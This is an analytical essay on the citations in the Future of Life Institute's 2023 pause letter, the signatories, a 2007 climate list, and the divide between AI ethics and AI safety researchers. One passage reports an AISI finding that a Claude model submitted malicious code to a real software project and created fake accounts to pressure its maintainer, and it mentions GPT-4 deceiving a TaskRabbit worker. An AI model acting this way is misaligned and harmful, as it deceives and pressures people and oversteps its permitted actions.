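Greenberg named several ways that citing authors had distorted their sources. In "citation diversion", an author cites a paper but changes its meaning. A "dead end citation" leads to a paper that doesn't address the claim. Nine of the 37 citations for one part of the belief were of this kind. In "citation transmutation", a hypothesis turns into a fact through citation alone. One group had written that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited the group's paper as support for the statement that the deposits come first.

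Transmutation best describes what went wrong in footnote 1. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had called their central idea a hypothesis, and Hendrycks and Mazeika had called their list of hazards speculative, but FLI cited both papers for what research had "shown". Reuters then strengthened FLI's own claim in the same way, reporting that such systems "pose" profound risks when the letter said they "can pose" them. Gebru charged that FLI had cited her paper for the opposite of its message, which would be citation diversion. That charge is harder to sustain, because the paper does warn of serious harm.

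The comparison is limited because Greenberg needed hundreds of papers to show that authors were systematically ignoring contrary evidence, and one footnote can't show that. He also studied how a belief spread and didn't test whether it was true.

### Checking citations by machine

Software can now do some of this checking, though it has been better at finding invented sources than misused ones. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer science papers and found invalid references in 1.07% of the papers. Its program checks whether a cited work exists by comparing titles with databases and the web. All twelve works in footnote 1 exist, so FLI's letter would have passed this check. *GhostCite* cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* for the idea that language models put the structure of language above its truth. The argument in *Stochastic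 Parrots* is about meaning, so a strict reader might call this citation a minor quotation error.

Deciding whether a source supports a claim is harder. Huang and colleagues trained language models to label a citation as supported, contradicted or not addressed by its source. They measured performance with F1, a score that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms, averaged over the three labels. The best model scored 87% on simplified scientific claims, but none scored much above 50% on 222 real citations from journals. The models were either small or from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

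Before training, one model labelled 87% of the examples as supported. It wrongly accepted a claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months. The source's abstract contained neither figure, but the model accepted the claim because it and the abstract were both about sudden infant death. Someone who skims footnote 1 and sees twelve titles about the dangers of AI can make the same mistake.

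Results also depend on how strict the checker is. Goo, Kim and Han (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran different checking programs on the same AI-written answers and found unsupported-citation rates from about 3% to about 18%. The programs mostly agreed about which citations were sound but not about which to flag. Human raters also disagree. Jergas and Baethge describe one study in which agreement on minor errors was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two careful readers could therefore reasonably grade several of FLI's citations differently.

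### What the error rates mean for an open letter

At the 2025 rate of 16.9%, a list of twelve independent citations would contain about two errors on average. The chance of at least one error would be 89%, and the chance of at least one major error would be 63%. A couple of bad citations in footnote 1 would therefore be roughly what one expects from a medical journal, and weak evidence that FLI meant to deceive anyone. Baethge and Jergas note that even major errors can result from haste or an honest misreading.

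FLI's two disputed citations may not be those two errors, because authors can object to an accurate citation and overlook a bad one, as the jobs study's authors may have done. Readers also can't tell from the average whether a particular citation is wrong; they have to read the source.

The rates may not apply to open letters either. Both meta-analyses left out references on the web and in advertisements, which probably resemble a campaign letter more than medical articles do, and few of the underlying studies covered editorials. Journal articles also have reviewers, although 76.7% of those surveyed by Xu and colleagues said they don't check references thoroughly. FLI had fewer citations to check than most journal authors do, and was asking for something far more consequential. A high error rate in medicine is a reason for medical authors to be more careful, and it doesn't excuse FLI.

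### The citations FLI kept

The Future of Life Institute made a PDF of the letter on 5 May 2023, five weeks after the Reuters story. Footnote 1 still cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper, with no comment on either. By then the institute had updated other parts of the document, including the signature count and a closing paragraph with links to its FAQ and policy recommendations.

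If citing a work means only that it supports the writer's point, FLI was entitled to keep citing both works. Authors have no veto over who cites them, and a writer who dropped every source whose author complained would end up citing only people who agreed with them. But Tegmark had said that a citation implies the author's endorsement, and by May FLI knew that Bender and her co-authors refused theirs. By his standard, the citation of their paper was now false. FLI should have either removed it or given up his defence of it.

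FLI had a reason to leave the letter's text alone, since thousands of people had signed that version. It could have kept the text and added a line to the footnote saying that Bender and colleagues reject the description "human-competitive intelligence", and that the letter cites their paper for its evidence of harm from language models.

### The sentence in late 2026

Later evidence doesn't affect whether FLI cited a paper accurately in 2023, because that depends on the paper and the sentence citing it, and neither has changed. The evidence for the sentence itself is much stronger than it was in 2023, and whether it is true can change as AI does.

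Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. "Human-competitive" now fairly describes such systems' performance on a good deal of paid work. The index doesn't measure understanding, so it doesn't help settle the dispute over the word "intelligence".

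More direct evidence of risk also exists. The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, in a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It found that no harm resulted. FLI had nothing comparable to cite in March 2023, when its best example was GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker with prompting from testers. The objectors' point about responsibility also applies to the 2026 case, because people chose to run the model with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

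## Two comparisons: the letter's own signatories and a 2007 list of climate scientists

FLI also relied on researchers' names more obviously, by collecting signatures. Unlike the cited researchers, the signatories had chosen to support the letter, but a surprising number of them disagreed with it too. In 2007, two American writers went much further than FLI by turning the citations in their book into a list of 500 scientists who supposedly doubted man-made global warming.

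### Why people signed a letter they disagreed with

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. Both were MIT students, and they wrote the paper for a class. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and to nearly every other early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, of which 21 were interviews and the rest written answers.

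Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's fear of catastrophe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought FLI had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

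They signed mainly to get attention for the subject. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Winfield, the robot ethicist, wanted regulators to act. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected it to have an effect because of who else had signed. The famous names were therefore attracting other signatories, including people who disagreed with the text.

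Some of the respondents shared the concerns of the letter's critics. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and several others worried about misinformation or the power of a few companies. They differed from Gebru and her co-authors mainly in thinking that the letter would help, despite any faults.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and had "unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of their emails led to a contribution, and signatories with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves. The study therefore can't show how common such disagreement was among the thousands who signed, but a few clear cases are enough to show that signing didn't imply agreement with the letter. Vice also reported that Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he didn't think a six-month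 pause was the best idea.

A statement that asks for less can avoid some of this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* "don't want a pause" either. But that statement did not ask for one, so signing it did not contradict their views.

### Signing and being cited

Anyone who signs a document takes some responsibility for it. Vardi could have refused to sign, so he was partly responsible if his signature misled people about his views. The cited authors had no such choice. FLI did not need their permission to cite their work, so a citation is not evidence of what they thought of the letter.

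In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute accepted that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". On the same day, Reuters published Tegmark's claim that citing people means they endorse the sentence that cites them. By these standards, Vardi could sign the letter while rejecting its opening sentence, but Bender counted as endorsing that sentence even though she had not signed.

Struckman and Kupiec, by contrast, had their interviewees read and approve what the paper said about them. The two students sent 143 emails for a class paper, over three times as many as FLI would have needed to ask every cited author.

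### The false signatures

Some people named on the letter had not signed it. Vice reported that impostors had signed as Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. FLI blamed the fake signatures on a leak of the embargoed letter.

This explains the first false names but not the later ones. Aguirre told Gorrell that FLI had removed the fake signatures of Altman and Bill Gates and tightened its checks. Yet Altman's name appeared again after the embargo had ended, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. FLI seems to have displayed names before checking them properly, which would have caused trouble even without the leak. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that some of the names shocked them and that the list was "basically impossible to vet".

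The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dealt with mistaken signatures much more thoroughly than with the disputed citations. The letter's web page now gives an address for anyone who believes FLI added their signature by mistake. On another of its open-letter pages, FLI describes checks on every published signature, including email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. The letter's page gives cited authors no similar way to object, and in 2026 footnote 1 still listed all twelve works without comment.

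One reason for the difference is that a false signature is easier to correct than a disputed citation. LeCun knows whether he signed, so FLI only had to ask him. Asking Bender would not settle whether her paper supports the letter's opening sentence.

### The list of 500 climate scientists

The climate list came mainly from the citations in a book by Dennis Avery of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and Fred Singer, a retired professor at the University of Virginia (Avery, 2007). In the book, they argued that the climate warms and cools in a natural cycle of about 1,500 years. Avery described the list as naming more than 500 researchers whose studies provided evidence for seven conclusions. The first was that a natural cycle, not the burning of fossil fuels, had caused most of the recent warming. Another was that further warming would probably reduce human deaths.

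Avery wanted the number of names to count against the scientific consensus. He said in a press release that the list made "a mockery" of claims that scientists blamed humans for the warming (reposted in Religiopolitical Talk's *500-Hundred Published Slams Against Anthropogenic Global Warming*, 2007). The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago, posted the list on its website under the headline "500 Scientists with Documented Doubts of Man-Made Global Warming Scares".

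The protests began in April 2008, when DeSmog, a Canadian blog that campaigns against climate sceptics, wrote to some of the scientists. According to DeSmog's *500 Scientists with Documented Doubts* (2008), its manager emailed 122 of them, and three dozen objected within a day. DeSmog's *Heartland Still Misrepresenting 500 Scientists as "Co-authors" of Denial Paper* (2008) put the number of objectors at six dozen, out of fewer than 150 scientists contacted. Most of those it quoted wanted Heartland to remove their names, and a few threatened legal action.

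The complaints about the 2007 list were as mixed as those about the pause letter. David Sugden, a geographer at Edinburgh, objected because of his views: "I have spent the last 20 years arguing the opposite." Robert Whittaker of Oxford did not believe his work could support any of the statements. John Clague of Simon Fraser University was outraged that Heartland had called him an "author". Ming Cai, a meteorologist quoted in DeSmog's *Outrage in the Climate Science Community Continues Over the "500 Scientist" List* (2008), said that his publications did not support the headline and that Heartland had damaged his reputation by listing him without permission.

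The evidence about these protests is thin. The Christian Science Monitor's *Debunking the debunkers* repeats DeSmog's figures, and there seems to be no independent survey of the scientists. About half of the scientists DeSmog emailed objected, but DeSmog chose whom to email, so the proportion may be different for the whole list.

Joseph Bast, Heartland's president, asked why the scientists had waited seven months to complain. DeSmog's *Heartland Institute Backs off Fraudulent List* (2008) suggests that they didn't read what Heartland published. Dozens of people had said nothing about the list and then objected as soon as they heard of it. So some of the cited authors whose views on the pause letter went unreported might also have objected if anyone had asked them.

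### What Heartland changed

Bast told the NZ Herald that Heartland had changed "with Documented Doubts of" in its headline to "Whose Research Contradicts". He blamed the original wording on the public relations department and said there would be no further changes. Heartland kept the names and published a second list of 700. Bast thought the scientists had no legal or ethical right to demand removal from a bibliography and should have responded with scholarly argument.

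Bast was right that authors can't veto citations, but the document that readers downloaded from Heartland's site was headed "Co-authors: Alphabetical List" and, according to The Christian Science Monitor, included no publications. Heartland explained in its *Heartland response to Greenpeace news release* that these people were co-authors of the cited studies, not of anything by Avery or Singer. The compilers may well have meant this. A statement in the US Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *2007: Global Warming Alarmism Reaches A Tipping Point* (2007) also counts the "coauthors" of studies cited in Avery and Singer's book. But a reader who found 500 names under that heading, with no studies listed, could easily have made Clague's mistake.

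Bast also said that including scientists who believed in man-made warming had been a major point of the list. Citing opponents can be fair, because their evidence is often especially convincing, but the cited work has to contain that evidence and readers need to know that its author disagrees. Hudson had acknowledged in its press release that some of the researchers would not call themselves sceptics, but Heartland's original headline gave the opposite impression.

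At least one of the listed studies contained no evidence of the 1,500-year cycle. The New Zealand blog Hot Topic checked a 1995 paper by climate scientist Jim Salinger, which Avery and Singer had listed among studies that found the cycle. The paper was about daily maximum and minimum temperatures in the south-west Pacific and mentioned no cycle of any length. It named greenhouse gases, along with changes in cloudiness, as a plausible cause of the warming. Salinger told the NZ Herald that natural variation alone could not explain the late twentieth-century warming, and that Heartland was still misrepresenting him.

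One paper is a tiny sample, but the list also had a more general problem. Cook (2007), in *Do 500 scientists refute anthropogenic global warming?*, pointed out that the list's compilers relied mainly on studies showing that the climate had changed in the past or that the sun affected it. Such studies can be correct without showing that the present warming is natural.

### The cases compared

| | Signing the pause letter | Being cited in footnote 1 | Being on the climate list |
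|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Required, though impostors got round it | Not required | Not sought, according to those who objected |
| Accuracy | False for the impostors' entries; true of people like Vardi only as a sign of general support | Uneven: all twelve works are relevant, but few fit the whole sentence | Original headline false for dozens of people; the one study checked did not support the claim |
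| Remedy | FLI removed false names and tightened its checks | None; FLI kept all twelve works | Heartland changed the headline and kept the names |
| Effect on public belief | Not measured separately from the letter's | Not measured | Not measured |

Avery and Heartland attributed a conclusion to named people, while FLI cited researchers' work in support of one sentence. The climate list was also much less accurate, because Sugden and Salinger rejected the conclusion attributed to them, whereas Bender and Dori-Hacohen had at least warned of serious harm from AI, as the letter did. Gebru complained that FLI had cited her paper for the opposite of its message, but that complaint fits Salinger's case better than hers.

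Heartland defended itself by retreating from a claim about what scientists doubted to one about what their research showed, which readers could at least check. Tegmark defended FLI in the opposite way, turning its claim about research into one about what the researchers believed.

It is harder to say whether either campaign changed public opinion. *Measuring the Machine* mentions a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities in which 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a similar figure and mentions a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. These polls don't show whether the letter had persuaded the respondents. To isolate the footnote's effect, researchers would have to show the letter with its citations to some people and without them to others, and nobody seems to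 have done so.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) said the debate over the letter had "deepened public unease" about AI, which is plausible but only a journalist's impression. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that FLI had lost credibility with developers. He blamed the letter's moral tone, which he called "virtue signaling", and did not mention its citations.

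There is even less evidence about the climate list's influence, though some people evidently misunderstood what it was. Readers of Hot Topic complained that a Wisconsin newspaper had described it as a list of "scientists and business leaders", and that the commentator Alan Caruba had called it a petition, although none of the 500 people listed had signed anything.

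## Relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers after the letter

Nine months after the pause letter, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The word "nascent" suggests that the conflict began with the letter. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas revised the paper in September 2024 as *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, writing that the tensions had been "present for several years" and that press coverage, open letters and social media had made them more noticeable.

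The later account fits the record better. In December 2022, Gebru published a Wired article titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many safety researchers belong to it. Earlier that year, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had offered their paper as a way to connect the two fields, which implies that the fields were already divided.

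Bender objects to calling this gap a schism, and titled a 2023 blog post "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". The history largely supports her, because a schism splits a single group and the two fields have different origins. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. AI safety has roots in control theory and now draws many of its members from a community formed around existential risk. Many people in the two fields had never dealt with each other, so there was little trust between them for the letter to destroy.

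The letter may still have worsened relations between particular researchers. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers' trust in one another before and after March 2023. Bristow and colleagues wrote that the perceived conflict affects how far people in AI governance can trust each other and collaborate, but they didn't measure this. In a small sign of strain, the 2023 version of their paper withholds some references and the names of everyone who commented on the draft because of the "sensitivity of the topic".

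### Complaints on each side

Many AI ethics researchers felt that safety researchers had belittled them. Some had warned about biased software for years but received little attention or money. Others had lost their jobs for it, often at companies that later invested heavily in AI safety. They also thought safety researchers reasoned badly, by assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They saw safety researchers as a narrow, privileged group that had mistaken its own fears for everyone's. Bender wrote that such people are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first".

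Safety researchers complained that AI ethics researchers dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI with insults instead of sound arguments. Critics had described their concerns as pseudo-religious, a fetish and "criti-hype", and had called language models "spicy autocorrect". One person described a taboo under which anyone who raised such fears would be "treated like a crazy person" and find it harder to get work. Many also resented the claim that their field descends from eugenics, because they thought it lumped together quite different ideas.

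Some of the ill feeling came from differences in how the two groups talk. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the risk of rogue AI. Such directness may be normal among safety researchers, but the people they asked felt interrogated.

The two groups disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control, and politeness would not have settled that. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will regard money spent on preventing it as wasted and may suspect the motives of those who ask for it, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten will find indifference reckless. Bristow and colleagues also found a difference in values. Safety researchers mostly try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority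 to those who already bear most of the burdens.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that weren't really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

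Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match would score 0.75 and count as mixed. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed. They scored authors the same way and examined the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% were within one community.

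The two communities were largely separate. There were 1,233 authors with only safety matches and 1,003 with only ethics matches. If these authors had chosen co-authors within this group at random, only about half of their links would have stayed within one community. Chains of co-authors also linked the two communities less often than chance would predict. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

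However, 51.0% of the 4,564 authors were themselves classed as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. One stray keyword is enough for an author to be classed this way, so the figure probably overstates how many worked in both fields. Even so, it suggests that the two fields were not completely separate.

The study's other well-known result is weaker. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. Their detailed results are similar for authors, with the best-connected 5% lying on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two sides. But the figure was 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. In most research networks a few prolific people connect everybody else, and the division between safety and ethics adds very little to this concentration. The Roytburg and Miller paper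 in the 2026 conference proceedings repeats both figures.

Co-authorship depends on shared methods, departments, grants and conferences as well as on trust. A linguist and a control theorist may respect each other but have no research topic in common. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation, and that researchers may influence each other without writing papers together. They also left out preprints, journal articles and books. FLI cited only two of the twelve works in footnote 1 as papers from the conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, and these happen to be the two whose authors objected.

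The study also does not measure the letter's effect, because its main results pool the years 2020 to 2025. Researchers could use the same data to check whether links between the communities became rarer after March 2023, but it would be difficult to separate the letter's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had appeared a few months earlier and brought many new researchers into both fields.

Roytburg and Miller's study cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* for the argument that longtermism diverts resources from present harms. But Bender and Gebru's 2021 paper doesn't discuss longtermism, though both have criticised it elsewhere.

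### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several forms of the charge that discussing existential risk distracts from present harms. Some critics worry that it draws away attention and resources in general. Others accuse companies of talking about future catastrophes to look responsible and escape pressure over what they are doing now. Gebru has called such talk a diversion by people who are heavily invested in AI companies.

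Public attention is the easiest of these to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

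Headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such immediate harms by 0.18 points. In every group, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

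One result in the second experiment favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

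These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which implies that it could sometimes be. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further, concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

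Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract from other concerns about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get people involved in AI policy, argued that campaigns about existential risk had not mobilised the public for long. Their message tests supported the view that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises people's concern more than hearing about existential risk.

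### Funding and policy

The critics can answer that public opinion was never their main worry. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the claim that individuals are distracted, but point out that the results don't settle whether funding, agenda-setting and regulation are affected. This is a good answer, because a survey participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both, and a legislature may have time for only one AI bill.

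The evidence on these points is thin and mixed. Critics say safety groups have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic advisers in government, while some on the safety side deny that they have more resources. Roytburg and Miller found nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, which suggests that safety research had not pushed ethics research out of the main conferences. But two of their twelve conferences specialise in AI ethics, and paper counts don't measure funding. They also thought that major international reports on AI safety had largely neglected bias and fairness, and that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had ignored long-term catastrophe.

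*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* more firmly supports the charge about companies. Talk of existential risk helps companies attract investors and staff and shape regulation, so academics who sincerely fear a catastrophe can help them without meaning to. This is a reason to discuss the risk carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the risk is real.

Even proof that money had moved from one cause to the other wouldn't settle the argument. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) responded to a call in a *Nature* editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that view, moving some attention to extinction is justified unless its probability is tiny, and the two sides still disagree about that probability.

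### Three later statements

Campaigners kept writing open statements about AI after the pause letter. In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 FLI released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, also one sentence long, calling for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is longer and warns of a "race to replace" people in their jobs, relationships and decisions.

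| | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cited | None | None | None in the preamble, which argues from values |
| People consulted | Not named in the statement | Not named in the statement | About 90 people at a private meeting in New Orleans |
| Best-known signatories | Leading AI scientists and company heads | AI scientists, politicians, broadcasters, actors and Nobel laureates | AI scientists, political figures and a technology executive |
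| Both research communities? | Safety well represented; ethics unclear | Safety well represented; ethics unclear | Safety represented; ethics unclear |

None of the three repeats the pause letter's claim that research has "shown" a danger. The superintelligence statement treats scientific agreement as a future goal, so it doesn't need a footnote showing that scientists already agree. No drafter appears to have said that campaigners learned from the objections of 2023, and there are other possible explanations. A one-sentence statement has little room for a bibliography, and its drafters may simply have wanted as many signatures as possible.

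The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 134,015 signatures for the superintelligence statement, many more than the pause letter received. The new supporters were mostly from outside AI research. FLI's *Statement of shared principles on AI* names among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Stephen Fry. None of them is known for research in AI ethics. Such researchers may be among the thousands of less famous signatories, but the breadth FLI advertised was political and cultural.

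The Pro-Human AI Declaration shows this even more clearly. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans that brought together church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers. The Future of Life Institute's copy is dated 26 to 28 January 2026. Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, signed it with 904 other people and 313 organisations.

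It is closer to the objectors' concerns than the pause letter was. The preamble warns about power concentrating in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", which Gebru and her co-authors had accused FLI of ignoring. It also condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru has criticised much the same people, although she considers FLI part of the problem.

### The objectors and FLI by 2026

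In 2023 Bender objected to the phrase "human-competitive intelligence". In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Companies use it for chess programs, protein-folding software and chatbots, which makes separate tools look like one thing that can learn anything. She still denies that chatbots understand language.

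Much of the article is about power and responsibility. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot would serve as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender argues that if these decisions need judgement, elected officials who hand them over are avoiding their duty. Her doubts about what language models can do have become harder to defend as the models have taken on more professional work. But her point about Albania doesn't depend on those doubts, since officials can use a capable system to avoid responsibility as easily as a poor one.

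Gebru's fullest recent statement of her position is a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. According to Bender's summary, the paper traces the pursuit of AGI to a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traces those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. This argument goes well beyond the 2023 joint statement, which attacked longtermism in particular. Safety researchers resent this argument most, and some people outside the field agree with them that it conflates distinct ideas.

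Bender also draws on the 2025 paper that Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen co-wrote against the goal of AGI. She uses it to separate three meanings of "generalisation": a system that handles data it hasn't seen, a method that developers can apply to many tasks, and an algorithm that learns as flexibly as a person. She regards only the last as a seriously misguided aim. Dori-Hacohen had accepted parts of the pause letter and Mitchell had been scathing about it, so their collaboration suggests that the letter hadn't divided its critics.

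FLI remains concerned about superintelligence and has added campaigns about nearer harms. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, calling for three US policies to address present harms and emerging threats. In March 2026, according to Dawn (2026), it began an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in five US states where AI was already affecting the economy. That month it also announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps.

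FLI's most powerful opponents are now leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House. Dawn reports that they have fiercely criticized FLI, accusing it of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China. These critics want less regulation of AI companies, whereas Bender and Gebru, who had also accused FLI of fearmongering, wanted more. FLI and the objectors therefore have some opponents in common, though they still disagree with each other.

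### Attempts to work together

Researchers began trying to bring the two communities together soon after the letter. In 2023, they held informal discussions alongside a leading AI ethics conference and at a workshop run by Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Stanford also hosted a workshop on "sociotechnical" AI safety, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions using them.

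In a 2024 conference abstract, Bristow and colleagues proposed institutions with separate teams for different risks, projects that include people from many disciplines, experiments on disputed claims, and ways for the public to influence decisions about AI. They also asked researchers to be "surprising validators", who say openly when they agree with the other side. Gebru and her co-authors had done this in 2023 when they endorsed several of FLI's recommendations, although the press paid far more attention to their criticism. Hoes and Gilardi's study, the kind of experiment Bristow and colleagues proposed, narrowed the argument about distraction but did not end it.

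*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* acknowledges that a minority of people reject bridging the divide or finding value on "both sides", but it gives no figures. Their position makes sense if they believe, as Bender does, that warnings about all-powerful AI help the companies doing the damage. Some ethics researchers would cooperate if safety researchers admitted that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real.

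Roytburg and Miller suggested more technical forms of cooperation. One is a shared test that would require an AI system both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different social groups fairly. Another is to audit models for bias using the tools safety researchers have built to examine the inside of a model. They presented their paper at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to unite the two fields, and complained that even the conference's call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
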